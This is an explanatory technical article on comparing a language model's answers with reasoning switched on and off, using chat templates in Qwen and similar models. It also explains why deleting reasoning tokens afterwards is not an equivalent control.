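# Comparing a language model with thinking on and off: chat templates, fixed weights, and why deleting reasoning tokens is a different test

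## How thinking is switched on and off in one set of weights

A hybrid model is a language model trained to answer in two modes with one set of weights. In thinking mode it writes a reasoning trace, which is working text between two tags, before answering, and in non-thinking mode it answers directly. Qwen3, a family of open-weight models that Alibaba's Qwen team released in April 2025, is hybrid, as are DeepSeek V3.1, Llama-Nemotron and Tencent's Hunyuan models. A few tokens in the prompt determine which mode Qwen3 uses.

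Developers built the switch largely to avoid the cost of running two models side by side. Researchers also use it to study how thinking affects a model's answers, such as whether it makes them more accurate or less safe. This requires a version of the same model that answers without thinking, which a hybrid model provides. How good a control that version is depends on exactly what the switch changes.

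### Tokens, weights and attention

A language model works on tokens: words, pieces of words, punctuation and special markers, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it and runs the model again on the longer sequence, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 such steps. If *c* stands for the prompt and *y* for the text that follows it, the probability of the whole text is the product of the steps:

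$$p_\theta(y \mid c) = \prod_t p_\theta(y_t \mid c,\, y_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the weights, the billions of numbers set during training. They stay fixed while the model answers. Two answers from the same weights can therefore differ only if the model's input tokens differed or the software picked differently among likely tokens.

Inside the model every token passes through a stack of layers. The vector that one layer passes on to the next is the token's hidden state at that point. Attention is the step in which a token takes in information from the tokens before it. The layer computes a key and a value for each token; the current token computes a query, compares it with the earlier keys, and draws on the earlier values in proportion to the match. Attention in these models runs backwards only, so the keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, and the software stores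 them in what engineers call the KV cache. (Recent models use this mechanism more sparingly. In Qwen3.8-27B only every fourth layer has ordinary attention, according to Qwen's own model card, and the others keep a running summary of fixed size.)

A reasoning trace is more text in the context, which the model can attend to as it generates the answer. If two prompts begin with the same tokens, the model's hidden states are the same in both at every position before the first token that differs.

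A chat application holds a list of messages, each with a role such as "user" or "assistant", but the model reads a single sequence. A small program called the chat template converts the list into that sequence and marks where each turn begins and ends. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) describes it as a translator between the two formats. The template also contains the switch that turns thinking on and off.

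### The two prompts

Suppose the question is "What is 17 × 24?" and there is no system message (optional opening text in which an operator gives general instructions). The table below lists, in order, the pieces of text the model receives from the Qwen3 template in each mode, with the special markers described in words.

| Piece of the prompt | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Start-of-turn marker, the word "user", line break | yes | yes |
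| What is 17 × 24? | yes | yes |
| End-of-turn marker, line break | yes | yes |
| Start-of-turn marker, the word "assistant", line break | yes | yes |
| Opening thinking tag | no | yes |
| Blank line | no | yes |
| Closing thinking tag | no | yes |
| Blank line | no | yes |
| *What the model then writes* | *opening tag, trace, closing tag, answer* | *answer* |

Each tag and each blank line is one token, so the last four pieces are four tokens, which form the empty thinking block. The non-thinking prompt is the thinking prompt followed by these four tokens.

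With thinking on, the prompt stops where the assistant's turn begins and the model writes the opening tag itself, as Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. So the original Qwen3 can technically skip thinking even when thinking is on. QwQ, an earlier reasoning model from the same team, could not, because its template always wrote the opening tag.

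The chat template adds the empty block, but descriptions of the switch sometimes attribute it to the model. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026), which trains Qwen3 entirely in non-thinking mode, says at one point that the setting causes the model to emit the block and shortly afterwards, correctly, that the template prepends it. The template adds the block only if `enable_thinking` is explicitly set to false, and otherwise leaves the prompt unchanged. A misspelled or misplaced setting can therefore leave thinking on without any error message. For Qwen3.8, local servers expect the setting inside a field named `chat_template_kwargs`, whereas the company's cloud service takes it directly. Printing the rendered prompt once before a long run shows whether the block was added.

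### Later Qwen templates

In later versions, the two prompts no longer differ by exactly those four tokens. The template packaged with *FRIDAY-35B* (2026), user dangell7's fine-tune of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, writes the opening tag in both modes. With thinking on, the prompt ends with that tag and a single line break, so the model starts generating inside the thinking block. With thinking off, the prompt ends with the same four tokens as before. Because a single line break and a blank line are different tokens, the two prompts diverge immediately after the opening tag, and the thinking prompt is no longer a prefix of the non-thinking one.

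This change is small for most purposes, and it prevents the model from skipping the opening tag when thinking is on. But the generated text then has a closing tag without an opening one. The notes to *Enhanced Qwen 3.8 Chat Templates for vLLM*, a third-party set of modified templates, warn that the serving software needs a parser that can handle this. A scoring script that deletes everything between a pair of tags would find no pair and would grade the trace along with the answer.

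Qwen3.8 adds a larger difference, because its template also puts an instruction about reasoning effort into the system turn. The effort can be set to low, medium or xhigh. At xhigh, the default, the instruction begins "Reasoning effort is set to xhigh. Please think carefully through the task", as quoted in Guigand's *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates* (2026). *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026), which ran several of these models in both modes, also notes that Qwen3.8-27B's system turn contains its reasoning setting when thinking is on.

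| Template | Thinking on: end of prompt | Thinking off: end of prompt | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | start of the assistant's turn | empty thinking block | none |
| Qwen3.6, as packaged with *FRIDAY-35B* | opening tag, line break | empty thinking block | none |
| Qwen3.8, default effort | opening tag, line break | empty thinking block | effort instruction in the system turn when thinking is on |

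With default settings, switching thinking off in Qwen3.8 therefore also removes a request to be careful and thorough from the prompt. The request comes before the question, so the hidden states for the question's tokens differ too. In Guigand's modified template, the medium level adds no text. If the official template treats medium the same way, that level would give a closer match, but a researcher would need to check the rendered prompt to confirm this.

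Guigand also reports that the official Qwen3.8 template fails outright when thinking is off, but this seems to be wrong or out of date for the 27B model. Qwen's card gives working instructions for `enable_thinking=False`, and *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* lists the same setting for its runs.

### How Qwen3 learned to obey the switch

The four tokens work only because Qwen trained the model on examples in which a direct answer follows an empty block. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages of training for the two flagship models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B.

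The team began by training the model to reason. It first fine-tuned the model on long worked solutions to problems in mathematics, code, logic and science. It took most of the solutions from QwQ-32B and excluded any problem that an older model could solve without step-by-step reasoning. It then used reinforcement learning on only 3,995 problems, rewarding the model for answers that an automatic checker accepted. Over 170 training steps, the larger model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 70.1 to 85.1 percent.

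The model learned to answer without a trace only at the third stage, which the team named Thinking Mode Fusion. The team fine-tuned it on a mixture of thinking and non-thinking examples. To make the thinking examples, they had the model from the second stage answer the first-stage problems and kept the good responses, so that the new training would not damage the reasoning. The non-thinking examples came from a separate, broader collection that covered coding, mathematics, translation, creative writing, role-play and question answering. Each non-thinking example kept an empty thinking block before the answer. The team says this keeps the format consistent and lets developers prevent thinking by putting the empty block into the prompt themselves. A final round of reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task rewarded, among other things, use of the right mode.

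The smaller models, which most academic experiments use because they need less computing power, had a shorter training process. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), the models from 0.6B to 14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B learned both modes from the flagships. They first imitated the flagships' answers in both modes. They then wrote their own answers in one mode or the other, while training moved their next-token probabilities toward those of the larger model. This took about a tenth of the computing time of the four stages.

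Non-thinking mode is itself a trained way of answering. The model learned it partly from different material, after it had already been trained to reason at length, so turning thinking off does not restore the model as it was before reasoning training. The difference between the two modes therefore measures what thinking at answer time adds to a model that already has that training, but not what the training itself added.

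### Per-turn commands and earlier reasoning

Qwen3 also has a softer control. A user can write /think or /no_think in a message, or an operator can put either in the system message, and the model should follow it. During fusion training, the team put several of these commands in longer conversations and trained the model to follow the last one. Thinking is the default, so some training examples had no command.

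The two controls produce different prompts. With `enable_thinking=False`, the template adds the empty thinking block and leaves the question unchanged. With `/no_think`, the command becomes part of the user's message and the prompt ends at the start of the assistant's turn, so the model has to write the empty block itself, as in its training examples. The template setting is better for a controlled comparison because it keeps the question the same and doesn't rely on the model to follow the command.

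In a conversation with several turns, the original Qwen3 template finds the latest user turn that does not merely return tool output. It keeps the reasoning traces written after that turn and strips all earlier ones. The model's plan therefore stays in the context during a series of tool calls, but when the user asks something new, only the model's previous answers remain. A trace from the first question can then affect the second answer only through the text of the first answer.

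Qwen3.8 reversed the default. Its template keeps the traces of all earlier turns unless someone sets `preserve_thinking` to false. Qwen says this improves continuity in long agent tasks and reuse of the KV cache, since stripping a trace changes text that the software has already processed. The prompt therefore accumulates every trace if thinking is on throughout a conversation, and empty blocks if it is off. By the fifth turn, the two prompts may have little in common beyond the user's words, and a difference in the fifth answer could come from thinking at that turn or from any of the four earlier traces. Single questions avoid this problem because they have no earlier turns.

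### The comparison

The comparison at the centre of the method can now be put exactly. Take one set of weights θ and one question *q*. Render the question once with thinking on and once with thinking off, giving the prompts $c_{on}(q)$ and $c_{off}(q)$. Let the model answer both, and score the answers *a* with the same function *s*. The effect of thinking on that question is

$$\Delta(q) = \mathbb{E}[\,s(a) \mid c_{on}(q), \theta\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,s(a) \mid c_{off}(q), \theta\,]$$

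The averages are over the randomness in generation, which includes variation in both traces and answers when thinking is on. Δ therefore includes every effect of the mode signal: the trace's content, the extra computation the trace allows, and any habits of style or length that training attached to one mode.

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) used this design to study how well Qwen3 models from 1.7B to 32B follow instructions such as "no commas". Both modes used the same weights and unmodified task prompts, and always chose the most probable token, so random sampling did not add noise to the comparison. The scoring script removed the trace and graded only the final answer.

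Comparing a thinking model with a different model that does not think can distort the result, and figures in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) show how much. The paper compares Qwen3-8B in both modes with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model of similar size without a thinking mode. The tests are MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

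| Accuracy (%) | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 92.82 | 63.33 | 59.14 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 82.90 | 24.00 | 47.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.94 | 6.67 | 30.15 |
| Apparent effect of thinking, same weights | 9.92 | 39.33 | 11.21 |
| Apparent effect of thinking, two models | 32.88 | 56.66 | 28.99 |

On MATH500, comparing the two models would make the gain from thinking look more than three times as large as it does when thinking is switched on and off in one model. The extra gain reflects newer training data, reasoning training and whatever else changed between the two generations of models.

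A model trained only on non-thinking examples avoids the visible reasoning that can leak into a hybrid model's answers when thinking is off. Wang and colleagues also trained three models from a single base, one on thinking examples only, one on non-thinking examples only, and one hybrid. On MATH500, the purely non-thinking model scored 53.10 percent, while the hybrid scored 77.42 percent with thinking off. But the hybrid's "direct" answers averaged nearly 3,000 tokens and were full of words like "wait" and "hmm", so a good part of its score probably came from reasoning that had moved into the ordinary answer. However, separately trained models have different weights, so the gap between their scores does not measure the effect of thinking on one model's answers. Same-weights comparisons are still preferable for that purpose, provided the researcher checks what the non-thinking answers contain.

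The other common method is to add a sentence such as "think step by step" to the prompt. This keeps the weights fixed, but the extra sentence can alter the length and format of the answer in ways that have little to do with reasoning. Senthil Kumar chose the built-in switch partly to reduce this confound. The problem is worse on tasks with strict rules about form, because the working appears in the answer itself. For example, a response that had to avoid commas may fail because of a comma in step two. Built-in thinking keeps the working in a separate block that the script can remove before grading.

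Published scores for the two modes of one model sometimes reflect differences other than thinking. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Qwen3-235B-A22B scores 85.7 percent on AIME 2024 with thinking and 40.1 percent without, and 70.7 against 35.3 on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. Both modes use the same weights, but the team sampled at temperature 0.6 in thinking mode and 0.7 in non-thinking mode (a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely), and only the non-thinking runs had a penalty of 1.5 on tokens that had already appeared. For thinking mode on LiveCodeBench, the team also removed the prompt's instruction to return only the program. These choices are sensible for showing each mode at its best. Thinking surely accounts for most of such wide gaps, but the mismatched settings could easily obscure a difference of one or two points.

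## Choosing the non-thinking condition

Hybrid models have an official switch for turning thinking off, but many reasoning models do not. For those, some researchers insert an empty thinking block, or one containing a sentence that says thinking is over. Others lower the effort setting or use a separate model that never thinks. Most of these methods change something besides the trace, so the measured difference includes the effects of those other changes.

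### What a good control needs

A good non-thinking condition removes the trace and changes as little else as possible. That gives five requirements:

1. Both conditions use identical weights. Otherwise the difference in scores includes everything that separates the training of the two models.
2. The developer trained the model to answer in this mode. A model forced into an unfamiliar format may do badly because of the format, and the researcher would count the loss as a benefit of thinking.
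3. The two prompts differ by as few tokens as possible, and the question reads the same in both. An extra instruction can change the length or care of an answer by itself.
4. The context contains no earlier reasoning. If the model can attend to a trace from a previous turn, its answer may depend on thinking even though thinking is now off.
5. The researcher checks the output. If a setting silently fails, the "non-thinking" scores come from runs with thinking, and thinking appears to make no difference.

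The second requirement is the easiest to overlook. Let *c* be the prompt up to the point where thinking begins, *z* the trace and *a* the answer. In thinking mode the model generates a trace and then an answer, so the probability of an answer is

$$p_\theta(a \mid c) = \sum_z p_\theta(z \mid c)\, p_\theta(a \mid c, z)$$

With an empty block, *z* is empty and the answer comes from $p_\theta(a \mid c, \varnothing)$. Any model assigns these probabilities, even if its developer never trained it on empty blocks. Training on non-thinking examples shaped them directly in Qwen3, but in a model trained only on long traces they are a by-product of that training.

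The table applies the first three requirements to seven candidates. Whether they meet the fourth depends on the experiment, and all seven do if every question starts a new conversation. The fifth requirement applies to all of them.

| Non-thinking condition | Same weights | Trained mode | Change to the prompt | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official switch | yes | yes | four tokens in Qwen3, more in Qwen3.8 | first choice |
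| Soft command, such as `/no_think` | yes | yes in Qwen3 | extra words in the user's message | second choice, if the model obeys |
| Forced-empty block | yes | usually not | a few tokens | fallback for models without a switch |
| Immediate closing tag | yes | usually not | one token | fallback for models without a switch |
| Stub sentence saying thinking is finished | yes | no | a false statement in the thinking block | weaker fallback |
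| Lowest effort setting | yes | yes, as a way of thinking briefly | an instruction or a request field | comparing less thinking with more |
| Separate instruct checkpoint | no | yes | often a different template | comparing two models |

The official switch is the only candidate that meets the first three requirements without relying on the model to follow a command. Researchers should still read the template itself, because descriptions of it can be wrong. For example, BestHub's *How Qwen3 Controls Hybrid Reasoning with the enable_thinking Parameter* says that the default setting inserts a filled thinking block, but the template code on the same page adds nothing unless thinking is off.

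### The stub sentence

The stub method comes from *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, April 2025), published the same month Qwen3 was released. The main model tested was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on text from its own reasoning model, R1. It has no official switch for turning thinking off. The researchers wrote the thinking block themselves, with the single sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking", and the model continued from the closing tag.

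They tested this on seven benchmarks: three sets of competition problems (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023), the mathematics part of OlympiadBench, the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, and two sets of theorems to prove in a formal language, MiniF2F and ProofNet. They also ran 7B and 14B models on AIME and saw similar behaviour. Their measure was pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If a model gives *n* answers to a problem and *c* of them are correct,

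$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

where the average runs over problems. At *k* = 1 this is ordinary accuracy.

With no limit on length, the stub runs matched the thinking runs on both theorem-proving sets at every *k*, using less than a third of the tokens. On the other five benchmarks, they were less accurate at *k* = 1 but caught up on all five by the largest *k*, which was 64 for the small competition sets and 16 for OlympiadBench and LiveCodeBench.

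The researchers then gave both conditions similar token budgets. They measured the average length of the stub runs and set a slightly lower limit for the thinking runs. When a thinking run reached the limit, a script closed the thinking block and added "Final Answer:" to force a reply. On AMC 2023 with about 700 tokens, the stub runs scored 51.3 percent and the thinking runs 28.9 percent. With about 3,500 tokens, the thinking runs were ahead at *k* = 1, but the stub runs were ahead from *k* = 2. At that budget, at least one of many attempts was correct on 53.7 percent of AIME 2025 problems with the stub and on 40.0 percent with thinking. On LiveCodeBench, however, thinking was more accurate at *k* = 1 even on small budgets, perhaps because the stub hardly shortened the answers there.

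These results are good evidence for using the stub to save computation, which was Ma and colleagues' goal, but weaker evidence about how thinking affects a typical answer. At 700 tokens, the comparison is between short solutions, most of them complete, and long ones that a script has interrupted. A large *k* also hides differences in accuracy. A model that is right on one attempt in 20 has a 96 percent chance of at least one correct answer in 64 independent attempts, so it would look almost as good as a model that is right half the time. The relevant result for the effect of thinking, as defined earlier, is accuracy at *k* = 1 without a budget, where thinking was ahead on five of the seven benchmarks.

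The stub also differs from a trained non-thinking mode because nobody trained the model to solve problems this way. In R1's solutions to mathematics problems, the text after the closing tag is a tidy write-up of what the model already worked out in the trace. With the stub, the sentence in the block is false, and the model starts the write-up with no working to draw on. It may still solve the problem as it writes. In the published AIME example, it does so correctly in 373 tokens, against 6,099 with thinking.

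In the published examples, the user's message also differs between conditions. In the thinking condition, it ends with a request to think carefully and reason step by step. In the stub condition for the same AIME problem, the message asks for the answer "directly without any thinking process". The measured difference therefore combines the effects of three changes: the stub replaces the trace, the user's message loses the request to think carefully, and it gains a request to answer directly. A researcher who reuses the method can avoid the last two by keeping the user's message the same in both conditions.

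The result may not carry over to other kinds of reasoning model, because the stub was originally tested on the R1-Distill models, which were fine-tuned on worked examples. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) reports that models trained this way consistently skip to the answer when instructed to, while models trained by reinforcement learning often go on reasoning.

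### The immediate closing tag

*AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2025) dropped the sentence. The R1-Distill prompt ends with the opening thinking tag, and *AdaptThink* forced the next token to be the closing tag. This adds one token to the prompt, fewer than Qwen3's official switch adds.

The first test compared the two conditions using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH500, whose problems come in five levels of difficulty. The model gave 16 answers per problem in each condition, with a limit of 16,000 tokens. Accuracy on levels 1 to 3 was about the same with and without thinking, and slightly higher without it on level 1. The smaller 1.5B model lost accuracy everywhere without thinking. GSM8K in the table is a set of grade-school word problems.

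| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with thinking (%) | 79.0 | 80.6 | 29.4 |
| Accuracy with immediate closing tag (%) | 69.8 | 67.2 | 14.0 |
| Mean length with thinking (tokens) | 978 | 4,887 | 12,073 |
| Mean length with immediate closing tag (tokens) | 280 | 658 | 2,190 |

An unfamiliar format should hurt performance on easy problems as well as hard ones, so the 7B model's level 1 results suggest that the format does it little harm. The 1.5B model loses nine points on grade-school problems, but the experiment cannot show whether a small model needs the trace even for easy problems or handles the empty block badly. Bad handling would be much less likely in a hybrid model, because the developer trained it on empty blocks.

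Zhang and colleagues also show how far the forced condition is from the model's normal behaviour. Before their training, the model had a near-zero probability of closing the block immediately on the problems in their training set. They wanted to use reinforcement learning to teach it to skip thinking on easy problems, but the model would never have produced an example of skipping to learn from. So they fixed the first token during training, starting half the samples with the closing tag and half with a word that usually begins a long trace, such as "Alright". The reward counted correct answers and added a small bonus for skipping. Afterwards, the 1.5B model's answers were 53 percent shorter on average and its accuracy was 2.4 points higher.

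The trained model has learned to answer after an immediate closing tag, so the same one-token change meets the second requirement with this model. A researcher could force the closing tag in one condition and a thinking opener in the other, but the results would apply to the retrained weights, not the original R1-Distill model.

For Qwen3 and other hybrid models, the immediate closing tag has no advantage. Qwen3's training examples had a blank line inside the empty block and another after it, so a bare pair of tags differs slightly from what the model was trained on.

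### Students that never saw a closing tag

A stub can fail almost completely without changing accuracy, which makes the failure easy to miss. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained three small models, of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, on long solutions from larger reasoning models, after removing the thinking tags. The small models, or students, learned to reason at length, with frequent second thoughts, but were never trained on a token that marks the end of reasoning.

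The researchers then tried an adapted version of the stub, a prompt that says only that thinking is finished. They compared it with an edit to the weights. Each student's training had produced a weight change, ΔW, on top of a frozen model. From the students whose teachers still thought, they extracted a small set of directions, *V*, that those students' weight changes had in common. The changes in students whose teachers had stopped thinking largely lacked these directions. The set contained five to eight of the 16 main directions in each change. The researchers removed it from students whose teachers had thought at full length:

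$$\Delta W' = (I - VV^\top)\,\Delta W$$

The table gives averages over nine combinations of teachers and students on the first 200 problems of MATH-500. Reflective markers are expressions such as "wait", "hmm" and "double-check".

| Condition | Markers per 1,000 words | Tokens | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled student | 22.0 | 4,820 | 13.9 |
| Adapted stub | 16.2 | 4,570 | 13.9 |
| Thinking component removed from the weights | 0.6 | 1,075 | 24.7 |
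| Output cut to about the same length | 15.0 | 1,076 | 16.0 |
| Original student, before distillation | 0.4 | 813 | 26.9 |

The stub shortened the students' answers by 5 percent and removed about a quarter of the markers. Removing the component from the weights shortened them by 78 percent and removed nearly all the markers. The length of the answers shows that the students kept thinking with the stub in place. Accuracy was 13.9 percent with and without the stub, so someone who ran only that test and looked only at accuracy might have concluded that thinking has no effect.

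Removing the component changes the weights, so it cannot substitute for a control that leaves them fixed. With two of the three groups of teachers, removal brought the students back to within 1.3 points of their accuracy before distillation. In those cases, Kim and colleagues cannot tell whether they removed thinking specifically or most of what the students had learned from the teacher. Some of the gain in accuracy probably comes from students finishing their answers, since the unedited students got stuck in loops in 14 to 80 percent of responses, depending on the combination.

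These student models were fine-tuned on worked solutions, which the survey associates with obedience, but they still ignored the stub, probably because the closing tag was missing. The R1-Distill models had learned that a solution follows that tag, and Zhang and colleagues got short answers from the tag alone. The tag probably also had more effect than the sentence in the original experiment.

### Open models with and without a switch

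Some developers release thinking and non-thinking versions of a model as separate sets of weights. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) studied whether models notice impossible statistics when weighing several sources. They ran Qwen3-32B and three Claude 4.5 models with thinking on and off, but for OLMo they had to use two separate models, OLMo 3.1 32B Think and OLMo 3.1 Instruct. These also had different sampling temperatures and output limits (6,000 tokens for Think and 4,000 for Instruct), so a difference between their results could come from the weights, the sampling, the limit or the thinking.

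Alibaba also moved from hybrid to separate models for a time. The original Qwen3-4B is hybrid, but the 2507 versions are two models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Kim and colleagues used this pair as teachers and blended their weights in different proportions. A blend with 40 percent of the instruct model's weights still produced thinking, but at 60 percent the share of responses with a closing thinking tag had fallen by 90 percentage points. The weights determine the mode in these models, and no template setting can switch it.

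A thinking-only checkpoint may also accept a switch and ignore it. In a forum post titled *Disabling reasoning of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking per request*, a user of the serving software vLLM reports that the model kept reasoning whatever they tried, including `/no_think`. There is no reason to expect a checkpoint to respond to this command without the training on it that Qwen3 had. The name "Qwen3-4B" may refer to a hybrid or to a thinking-only variant. *Correct model card*, a change to the description of one such variant, added a note that the model "supports only thinking mode".

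Sources disagree about turning thinking off in Qwen3.8. Guigand's *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates* describes the official template as locked down and reports that it fails when thinking is off, but Qwen's instructions for the 27B model include an off setting. The official model cards largely resolve the disagreement, because Qwen3.8 is the name of two open models with different features. Qwen released Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B on 12 August 2026 and Qwen3.8-27B two days later.

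The 27B model officially supports both thinking and non-thinking modes. Its card has a section called "Instruct (or Non-Thinking) Mode", which also appears in FriendliAI's copy, *Qwen3.8 Highlights*. In a copy hosted by the AI company Interfaze, the 2.4T model's card lists non-thinking support as an extra feature of Qwen3.8-Max, the version Alibaba runs on its own servers. The downloadable 2.4T weights therefore have no officially supported non-thinking mode. Guigand offers one template for all sizes, so the reported failure may come from the larger model.

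| Open model | Thinking off with the same weights? |
|---|---|
| Qwen3, original release | yes |
| Qwen3 2507 versions | no, separate Thinking and Instruct models |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | no, always thinks |
| Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 | yes |
| Qwen3.8-27B | yes |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | not officially; the hosted Qwen3.8-Max supports it |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | no, separate Think and Instruct models |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | only by forcing the block closed |

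The entry for Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 is based on a reply in another vLLM forum thread, *Warning while serving Qwen/Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-FP8*. It is consistent with the Qwen3.6 template described earlier, which has an empty block when thinking is off. Zhu and Li list more models from 2025, including Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron, Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B and ByteDance's doubao-seed-1.6. Their list includes both models that a user can switch and models that switch automatically, so a researcher would have to check each one.

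Sampling settings can differ between the modes even with an official switch, as they did in Qwen3's published scores. Qwen's example request for the non-thinking mode of Qwen3.8-27B again includes a presence penalty of 1.5. Pradhan and Goley sampled Qwen3-32B at temperature 0.6 with thinking and 0.7 without, but used temperature 1.0 for the Claude models in both modes. A controlled comparison should keep the sampling settings the same, as they did for the Claude models.

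### Closed models

With a closed model, the researcher sends a request to a company's server and cannot see the weights or the final prompt. The request usually offers up to two controls, one that turns thinking on or off and one that sets the reasoning effort. Some models think adaptively, which means the model determines for each question whether to think and for how long.

*The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) records how several closed models responded to these controls in July 2026. Moon first compared the companies' documentation with the results of 19 small test requests, then made 360 calls on the 30 AIME 2026 problems.

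| Model | When the request leaves the settings out | When the request disables thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | thinks | server rejects the request |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | adaptive thinking at high effort | server accepts the request |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | no thinking, according to the documentation | server accepts the request |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | medium effort | not reported |

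For Fable 5, the server returned an HTTP 400 error that named the unsupported mode. Thinking cannot be turned off in this model, so it cannot provide the non-thinking control. The researcher can see this immediately from the error, whereas a server that ignored the setting would have returned ordinary-looking answers.

Omitting the thinking settings is risky because the default differs between models, even from one company. According to Anthropic's documentation, thinking is off by default in Opus 4.8 and adaptive by default in Sonnet 5. In Moon's main experiment, 140 of the 150 Sonnet 5 calls without settings used reasoning tokens, with a median of about 3,100 among those calls. When high effort was requested explicitly, 141 of 150 calls used them. A study that used Sonnet 5's default as its non-thinking condition would therefore have compared two thinking conditions.

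Sonnet 5 also shows why a reasoning-token count of zero proves little, although a positive count proves that the model thought. In the earlier test request, on an easy task about news headlines, Sonnet 5 with the same settings omitted returned no thinking block and a count of zero. This would happen if thinking were off, but also if an adaptive model skipped thinking because the question was easy. Moon therefore classed the result as indeterminate, and did the same for a zero count from Opus 4.8.

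The lowest effort setting has a similar problem. In preliminary runs at low effort, Sonnet 5 used only about 10 output tokens on each of two AIME 2025 problems, too few for any hidden reasoning. On the same-numbered problems from AIME 2026, it used 755 and 1,627 tokens, although the visible reply was still a short final answer. Moon suspects that the model had memorised the older answers. On unfamiliar problems, it still thought at low effort. An experiment with a low-effort baseline therefore measures the effect of more thinking over less, and the amount of thinking in the baseline varies from question to question.

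A researcher also cannot build a control by sorting an adaptive model's answers into those with and without reasoning tokens. If the model skips thinking mainly on easy questions, the answers without thinking will look better than they should. The amount of thinking also varies between identical requests. On one AIME problem, five calls to Sonnet 5 at high effort cost between $0.0006 and $0.39.

For Sonnet 5, the closest match would be two requests at high effort, one with adaptive thinking and one with thinking disabled. The server accepted the disabled request at high effort, but that does not show that the model stopped thinking. A better check is to send hard questions in both conditions and compare the number of billed output tokens with the length of the visible text. If the adaptive runs use thousands of tokens beyond the visible text and the disabled runs never do, thinking is very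 probably off in the disabled runs. The visible answers still need to be checked for reasoning that has moved into them.

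## Why deleting reasoning tokens is not the same as switching thinking off

An answer written with thinking on is still a thinking answer after the trace is deleted, because the model has already used the trace to write it. A researcher whose model has no working switch therefore can't get a non-thinking answer by deleting the trace. Likewise, a closed model that hides its trace and shows only a one-line reply may have reasoned for thousands of tokens to reach it.

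### The argument in symbols

Write *x* for the question, *r* for the trace and *a* for the answer. With thinking on, the probability of an answer is, as before, a sum over every trace the model could have written:

$$P_{on}(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r)$$

With thinking off, the empty block ∅ takes the place of the trace:

$$P_{off}(a \mid x) = p(a \mid x, \varnothing)$$

Deleting the reasoning trace *r* from a finished transcript leaves only the answer *a*. The probability of a particular answer is then the sum of the probabilities of all pairs (*r*, *a*) that contain it, which is still $P_{on}$. In causal inference terms, deletion averages over the traces, whereas switching thinking off is an intervention that fixes *r* = ∅ before the model writes the answer.

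The two distributions are the same if the trace doesn't affect the answer, meaning that $p(a \mid x, r) = p(a \mid x, \varnothing)$ for every trace $r$ the model might write. But a researcher can't assume this, because they are running the comparison to test it.

Suppose a model with thinking on writes a good trace 80 percent of the time and a bad one otherwise. It answers correctly 95 percent of the time after a good trace and 10 percent of the time after a bad one. With thinking off, it answers correctly 40 percent of the time.

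| Invented example | Runs | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking on, good trace | 800 | 760 |
| Thinking on, bad trace | 200 | 20 |
| Thinking on, total | 1,000 | 780 |
| The same runs with the traces deleted | 1,000 | 780 |
| Thinking off | 1,000 | 400 |

Thinking raises accuracy by 38 points here, but comparing the original runs with the stripped ones would show no effect. The thinking runs also can't be used to predict the 400. Selecting only the runs with bad traces doesn't help, because their accuracy is 10 percent, far below that of direct answering. A bad trace leads the model to a wrong answer that it might have avoided with an empty block.

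In principle, a researcher could weight each stripped answer in proportion to $P_{off}(a \mid x) / P_{on}(a \mid x)$. But $P_{on}$ is a sum over every possible trace, which nobody can compute when traces run to thousands of tokens. Calculating $P_{off}$ also requires the non-thinking prompt, and anyone who has that prompt can sample answers from it directly.

### Four ways to remove a trace

"Removing the reasoning" can mean at least four different operations. They differ in what the model can still read afterwards.

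| Operation | What still depends on the trace | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Strip the trace before scoring | the whole answer | grading |
| Delete it and have the model read the remaining text afresh | any answer text that remains | testing an answer without its trace |
| Evict its entries from the KV cache | remaining text, and the stored keys and values of every later token | saving memory |
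| Delete it from earlier turns of a conversation | earlier replies and actions | saving context, studying memory |
| *For comparison: thinking off from the start* | *nothing, as there is no trace* | *measuring the effect of thinking* |

Removing the reasoning tokens before scoring can't affect the model, because the model has already finished its output. Removing them is still the right way to grade, as in Senthil Kumar's tests of instruction following.

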